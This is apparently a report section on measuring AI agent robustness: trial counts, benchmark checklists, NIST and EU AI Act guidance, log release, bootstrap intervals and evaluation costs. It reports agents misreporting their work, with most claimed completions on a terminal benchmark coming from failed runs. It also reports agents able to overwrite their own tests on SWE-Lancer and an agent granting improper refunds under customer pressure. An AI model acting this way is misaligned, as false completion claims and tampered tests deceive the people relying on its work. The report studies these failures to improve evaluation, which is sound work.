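| Benchmark | Gap of 1.2 points | Gap of 3.4 points (the median) | Gap of 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
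| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

If a checklist required five runs, that would be enough to detect a typical gap on SpreadsheetBench but far too few on Terminal-Bench. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend using a power analysis before the experiment to calculate how many runs are needed, instead of requiring a fixed number.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

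*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known checklist specifically for agents. People from universities, companies and the UK's AI institute wrote it, and its use is voluntary. Its three parts cover whether the tasks test the intended ability, whether the grading is correct, and how the designers report results.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and none met every reporting item. These are some of the errors:

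| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38% success without any work |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their code | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
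| WebArena | The grader accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench error distorts robustness metrics even more than accuracy. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent would also have a pass^k of 38% for every k, perfect outcome consistency and a retention ratio of 1, because an agent that never acts isn't affected by repeated runs, reworded tasks or broken tools. The checklist's reporting items include a comparison with trivial agents like this one, and any benchmark that reports robustness should include it.

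Zhu and colleagues also recommend that a benchmark detect interruptions in outside services and stop the evaluation when they happen. A test that deliberately introduces tool faults must distinguish them from accidental ones, or the agent will face harsher conditions than those reported.

The checklist has 13 reporting items, including one on statistical significance. SWE-Lancer and the database benchmark BIRD both scored 0 on that item. However, a benchmark can meet it with one run per task, and none of the 13 items covers changed conditions, the severity of failures, the cost of running agents or the release of logs. Zhu and colleagues wrote the checklist to make success rates valid, which has to come first because every robustness metric is calculated from the same graded trials. But a benchmark could satisfy the whole checklist and still report only clean accuracy.

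### Guidance from NIST and the international network

The US standards institute NIST publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. The most relevant document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as an initial public draft, open for comment until March 31, 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results.

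Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, 2026) reviews the draft practice by practice. According to the comment, the draft focuses on measuring capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. The draft treats the number of trials per test item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that prompt formats and environmental conditions can change results in ways the statistics don't capture. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and it lists measuring worst-case behavior and releasing transcripts as emerging practices.

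The main disagreement is about what repeated trials are for. NIST's framing is right if the goal is an accurate average, and it usually favors more tasks over more trials. But an evaluator who follows it will run each task once or twice and never learn which tasks the agent solves every time. The Princeton researchers regard consistency as a result in itself, so they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their argument is the better one for agents that work unattended.

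They also ask for tests under perturbed conditions, the agent's own confidence ratings, the variance between runs of each task, the distribution of failures by severity, and the release of transcripts. Their warning that benchmark errors can distort reliability scores more than accuracy applies to any robustness metric. If the answer key is wrong, a confident and correct agent looks overconfident as well as inaccurate. When they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

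Two other NIST documents cover parts of the problem. NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026, describes statistical models that in many cases measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which test question answering rather than agents. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August, covers agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments. That flexibility helps a company test its own use of an agent, but two companies that follow the method could get results that aren't comparable.

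NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agentic evaluations because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and test environments. For agents, it refers readers to a protocol from the research group METR, the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, and NIST AI 800-2. Of the three, only NIST AI 800-2 is official guidance, and it is a US document focused on capabilities.

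### Publishing the logs

A log records everything an agent received, did and produced during a trial. If researchers publish their logs, other people can calculate metrics that the original report left out, or check whether the agent caused a failure.

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) showed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that large-scale agent evaluation is practical. They ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial, and shared every log. Five times as many trials would have cost about $200,000, which is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains such models.

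In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the leaderboard's software to study 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They then used language models to assess from the logs whether the answers deserved credit, and checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

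Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%, so the score nearly doubled because half the tasks had been almost impossible to pass. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, since a search that starts from tasks agents fail is unlikely to find tasks they pass when they shouldn't. For example, an agent that does nothing would still pass any remaining tasks in which the request is impossible to fulfill.

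The logs also showed differences that pass^5 does not measure. On 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues want developers and benchmark designers to release logs by default, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets require it. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults. They argue that reading logs is worth the expense because close reading of a few logs reveals more than extra trials would. They also argue that recognizing a specific behavior in a log is much easier than completing the task, in response to the concern that log reading depends on fallible language-model judges.

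One clear example is enough to show that a task is faulty. Consistency requires more evidence, because the log of a single successful trial can show how the agent succeeded but not how often it would succeed again.

### The Princeton recommendations

Three weeks before commenting on the NIST draft, the Princeton researchers sent a broader set of recommendations to CAISI, the NIST center responsible for AI standards. CAISI had asked about security, and Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argued that an agent that behaves unreliably can threaten the systems it works on even without an attacker.

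They recommend the protocol from their own study, with five runs of each task, perturbed conditions, confidence ratings, and measures of how often and how severely agents violate constraints. An agent should meet set thresholds before it moves from a test environment to real work, with higher thresholds for an agent that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. Companies should repeat the tests regularly, because providers update models often and newer models aren't always more reliable.

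The requirements should also rise with the agent's autonomy. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but that rate could be unacceptable when the agent's action is final. For autonomous work in critical infrastructure, the researchers expect the requirement to be between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they say no current agent comes close to meeting it.

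The recommended five runs can reveal an unreliable agent, but they are far too few to verify those thresholds, which would take from about 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure. A standard that sets a threshold should therefore also set the number of trials needed to verify it.

The submission also repeats the study's doubtful finding that agents often handle technical failures gracefully. A regulator who relied on it might leave out tests with failing tools, even though tool failures reduced agents' performance far more in *Bench2Robust* and AgentNoiseBench.

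*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes reporting rules that adopt most of the Princeton metrics. It adds the number of prohibited actions that an agent attempted and a safeguard blocked, and the time the agent took to return to a safe state. It reports each metric separately instead of averaging them into one score. It also requires testers to set minimum acceptable results before the runs. This rule is valuable because a developer who chooses the metric after the runs can often find one that ranks its own model first. The proposal doesn't fix the number of runs, but it suggests more where results vary or mistakes are costly.

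*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a six-part minimum standard that covers the exact model and its settings, the scaffold, the test environment, the outcomes, the results of repeated trials, and an archive of the agent's actions. The report on repeated trials should include costs, delays, how often people had to intervene, and how severe the failures were. The standard also separates outcomes into attempted, technically completed, completed within policy, and externally verified. A booking that an agent reported but never made would count only as attempted. However, the standard does not require tests under changed conditions.

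### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its robustness rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The rules would not normally cover an airline's refund agent.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can use measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. The wording covers tool failures and confusing user input quite well.

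Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. These requirements do not specify a metric, a number of trials or a minimum score. One provider could report a retention ratio and another the success rate under its worst condition, and a buyer could not compare the two.

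These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for turning the law's general wording into technical requirements. Their planned standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Existing international standards are narrower. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring classifier performance, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Neither was designed for an agent that may take a different sequence of actions on every run.

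### What developers publish about their own models

Bjarnason and colleagues say that running each task once is standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. Kirgis and colleagues write that developers currently ask the public to trust the benchmark results in their releases without evidence, because the logs stay private.

Large companies publish repeated-trial results in some of their benchmark work. Microsoft released pass^20 scores for Thinkingbox, and Google's Humanity's First Exam counts a family of questions only if a model gets them right consistently. Both compare models from several developers. Someone deciding whether to adopt one new model would need the same figures in its system card, the document in which a developer describes the model's tests and risks. A developer that has already run each task several times to get a steadier average can calculate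 pass^k from the same trials.

### Items against documents

In the table below, "partly" means that the item is optional, indirect or limited to some cases, and a dash means that the document doesn't list it as a recommendation or requirement. The entries for the NIST draft are based on the Princeton researchers' description of it, and the Princeton entries combine their response to CAISI with their comment on the draft. None of the documents requires the items in the last four rows, although Bjarnason and colleagues recommend considering pass^k. "Matched counts" are the number of tasks an agent solves only in the clean condition and the number it solves only in the perturbed condition.

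| Item | Bean and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Kirgis and colleagues | Princeton University's response and comment | *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | – | – | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Uncertainty of scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
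| Reworded requests or failing tools | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| Harmful failures reported separately | – | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cost | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Logs | – | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Minimum results set in advance | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Success on all k trials (pass^k) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
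| Worst result per task across variants | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Several strengths of one perturbation | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Matched counts | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

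## A robustness report filled in from published data

The figures a reader needs to compare agents under several metrics fit on one page. The table below gives eleven fields, the reason for including each, and the entries for GPT-5.2 on *OccuBench*. "Calculated" marks values derived from the published scores.

| Field | Reason | GPT-5.2 on *OccuBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, model version and scaffold | A score belongs to the whole combination, including the model's settings. | GPT-5.2 with reasoning on; no scaffold named with the results |
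| Tasks | Scores depend on the task version and on whatever simulates the user or tools. | 382 tasks from 100 scenarios; Gemini 3 Flash simulates the tools |
| Clean accuracy, with interval | Every measure of loss starts here. | 79.6% (75.5% to 83.6%, calculated) |
| pass^k, with k and n | An unattended agent has to succeed every time. | Not reported; apparently one trial per task |
| Success under each perturbation, with severity | Buyers can look up the faults their own tools have. | Two faults of two calls each: explicit 75.9%, silent 70.4%, mixed 67.0% |
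| Worst condition | Developers learn what to fix. | Mixed faults, 67.0% |
| Per-task worst case, with number of variants | Operators learn how many jobs survive every variant. | Not reported; 13% to 67% over three variants (calculated) |
| Drop from clean accuracy, with interval | A drop without an interval may be chance. | 12.6 points (6.4 to 18.8, calculated); ratio 0.84 |
| Safe and harmful failures | One harmful failure can cost more than many handoffs. | Not reported |
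| Cost | Agents with equal scores can differ severalfold in price. | Not reported |
| Location of the logs | Other people can check the grading and compute other metrics. | None on the project's website |

### The empty fields

The published scores put limits on two of the missing numbers. An average of 79.6% is compatible with any pass^5 from about 32% to about 80%. GPT-5.2 failed 92, 113 and 126 of the 382 tasks under the three kinds of fault, so it solved at least 51 tasks under all three, and the per-task worst case is at least 13%.

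Neither range would help someone decide which jobs to automate. But only pass^k needs new runs. Hu and colleagues could fill in the other four fields from their existing runs if they kept the transcripts and token counts.

The settings in the top two rows can change the score more than the faults did. GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% of the clean tasks with no reasoning and 82.2% at the highest reasoning setting. Its score of 79.6% fell to 74.3% when Qwen 3.5 Plus simulated the tools and to 42.4% when GPT-5.2 did.

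The pass^k field needs to state how pass^k is defined, as well as the values of k and n. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses pass^k to mean at least k successes in three trials. Its pass^1 for GPT-5.4 on telecom tasks is 94.4%, although the model's average success rate is 81.5%. Most other benchmarks would report the 94.4% as pass@3.

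### An interval for the drop

The interval of 6.4 to 18.8 points for GPT-5.2 treats the clean and mixed conditions as independent. If the faults made the model fail 48 tasks it had passed in the clean condition, and pass none it had failed, the interval would be 9.2 to 15.9 points. Anyone with the results for each task can estimate the interval without either assumption by bootstrapping, which means resampling the tasks.

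Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, because the standard formula works well. The bootstrap is more useful for a robustness report, which also includes ratios, pass^k and worst cases, because the same procedure handles all of them.

Here is an invented agent that attempted ten tasks five times with working tools and five times with failing ones:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
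|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| Successes with failing tools | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Successes lost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The agent fell from 76% to 60%, a drop of 16 points. To put an interval on it:

1. Draw ten tasks at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each task brings all ten of its runs with it.
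2. Calculate the drop for the drawn tasks. A draw of tasks 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10 has 10 lost successes out of 50, or 20 points.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the drops, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining drops run from 4 to 30 points. The failing tools probably hurt this agent, but ten tasks are too few to tell whether they hurt it a little or a lot. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because this kind of interval tends to be too narrow when there are few tasks.

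Treating the 50 clean runs as 50 independent results understates the standard error of clean accuracy, giving 6.0 points instead of the correct 10.7, which is based on the ten task averages. Resampling the two conditions separately is also a mistake, because it discards the pairing and widens the interval for the drop to roughly −15 to 47 points.

The same reasoning applies to rewordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. The 6.0 above is 44% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and repeated runs, so testers don't have to write the calculation themselves. Some agent benchmarks already work this way, including *RideWay*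 (2026), which resamples its 14 held-out tasks instead of individual trials.

Xie and colleagues give intervals of this kind for real agents. They searched for simulated-user personalities that make an agent fail while the task stays solvable, and ran each test task three times. GPT-5.4 lost 25.3 points on 54 telecom tasks, with an interval of 12.3 to 38.9. On 54 retail tasks it lost 6.8 points, with an interval of −5.6 to 19.8, so the retail result alone doesn't establish any loss. Without the intervals, readers might try to explain why the personalities lowered the agent's score less in retail than in telecom, when it isn't clear that they lowered its retail score at all.

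### What 3,000 runs cost

A full report covering 100 tasks in one clean and five perturbed conditions, with five trials per task in each condition, would require 100 × 6 × 5 = 3,000 runs per agent.

Published costs per run vary widely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where the median agent cost $0.44 per task on τ-bench's airline tasks and $3.26 on SWE-bench Verified. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance, 200 runs cost $0.78 to $2.98 per model with open-weight models and would cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list prices. Xie and colleagues estimate $2,300 for about 19,000 runs, including the cost of the simulated user.

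Terminal work costs more. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work by typing commands. The median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents up to three hours per task, and its costs range from $3.71 with Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 with GPT-6 Astra.

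| Source of the cost | Per run | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench*, open-weight models | $0.004 to $0.015 | $12 to $45 |
| Xie and colleagues, average run | $0.12 | $360 |
| *CFAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 prices | $0.29 | $855 |
| Ndzomga, τ-bench airline | $0.44 | $1,320 |
| Ndzomga, GAIA | $0.85 | $2,550 |
| Dong and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | $0.44 to $2.47 | $1,320 to $7,410 |
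| Ndzomga, SWE-bench Verified | $3.26 | $9,780 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | $3.71 to $397.16 | $11,130 to $1.19 million |

So a full report on a customer-service agent costs about as much as a laptop, and a company about to let the agent issue refunds has little excuse for skipping it. The cost depends as much on the model as on the task, though. The most expensive agent in Ndzomga's airline data cost $3.61 per task, or $10,830 for the full design. Token prices explain much of the difference in cost between agents. Kapoor and Stroebl list Claude Opus 4.1's input tokens at 150 times the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

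All of these costs come from ordinary runs, and perturbed runs will often cost more. An agent that retries a failed call takes more steps, and it normally sends the whole history to the model again at each one. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the first hour of a run accounted for 18% of spending and the third for 51%. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't, so a perturbation that turns successes into failures could raise the bill sharply. (These estimates leave out discounts for repeated text, which would shrink the difference.)

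### A design with 1,000 runs

A tester can cut the number of runs by two thirds by still running each clean task five times but running each perturbed version once. The resulting 500 clean and 500 perturbed runs would cost about $440 at the median airline price and $3,260 at the SWE-bench price.

This design still gives clean pass^5 and a per-task worst case over five variants. The clean runs also serve as a control for chance failures, because each task has as many clean runs as perturbed ones.

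The reduced design gives up pass^k under each perturbation, so an operator couldn't tell whether an agent that succeeded once with failing tools would do so again. It also measures the drops less precisely. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, random variation between runs of the same task adds 4.5 points to the standard error of each drop, compared with 2.6 in the full design. That is precise enough to find a 20-point weakness but not to rank two agents that are five points apart.

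Cutting repeats further makes sense only if nobody needs pass^k. In the same example, spreading 500 clean runs over 500 tasks would give clean accuracy a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.4 for five runs of 100 tasks. But many agent benchmarks have fewer than 500 tasks.

Ndzomga saves money by running fewer tasks instead, keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. When the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection method still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly, but predictions of the actual scores were much worse.

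The filter works well for a leaderboard but poorly for a robustness report, because it removes the tasks that nearly every agent solves. Those are the tasks a company is most likely to automate, and where a rare failure would matter most. Ndzomga also tested only rankings by ordinary success, so whether the filter preserves rankings by robustness is unknown.

Reusing other people's runs loses less information. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) argues that shared logs would let a research group spend its budget on new perturbations instead of repeating the baseline. In the 1,000-run design, a published set of clean runs would halve the cost. The essay overstates the savings when it claims that using each result twice would save more than all compression techniques combined, since it puts the savings from compressing agent benchmarks at 2 to 3.5 times. Old runs are usable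 only if the model, scaffold and tasks haven't changed, which is another reason to fill in the top two rows carefully.

### Who reads which field first

An operator of a customer-service agent should start with pass^k and then look at harmful failures, because nobody checks each conversation before the agent issues a refund. Microsoft's STATE-Bench reports pass^5 alongside the average cost of a task and a one-to-five score for the customer's experience, which includes whether the agent asked for consent before acting. Its four headline metrics don't cover failing tools, so the operator would still need the perturbation rows.

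A coding team with good tests can start by comparing agents on cost. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference in success between any two of the top ten agents on either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0. However, among the Terminal-Bench agents whose costs they could calculate, the median cost per run differed by a factor of 5.5. The team can't infer the cost per run from token prices alone, because the agent with the cheapest runs used the model with the most expensive tokens.

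This approach depends on the tests. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 92% of agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. The benchmark sends an agent back to work after each false claim, so a single run can add dozens of false claims to the count. Even so, a team that relied on agents' claims would merge a lot of broken code.

A regulator should first look at the number of harmful failures and the number of tasks and trials behind it. Even 3,000 runs without harm may rule out only harm rates above about 3%, rather than 0.1%, because the runs repeat the same 100 tasks. The regulator should then check the agent's version and scaffold, since the evidence covers only that combination, and read some of the logs to see whether the failures marked "safe" were safe.
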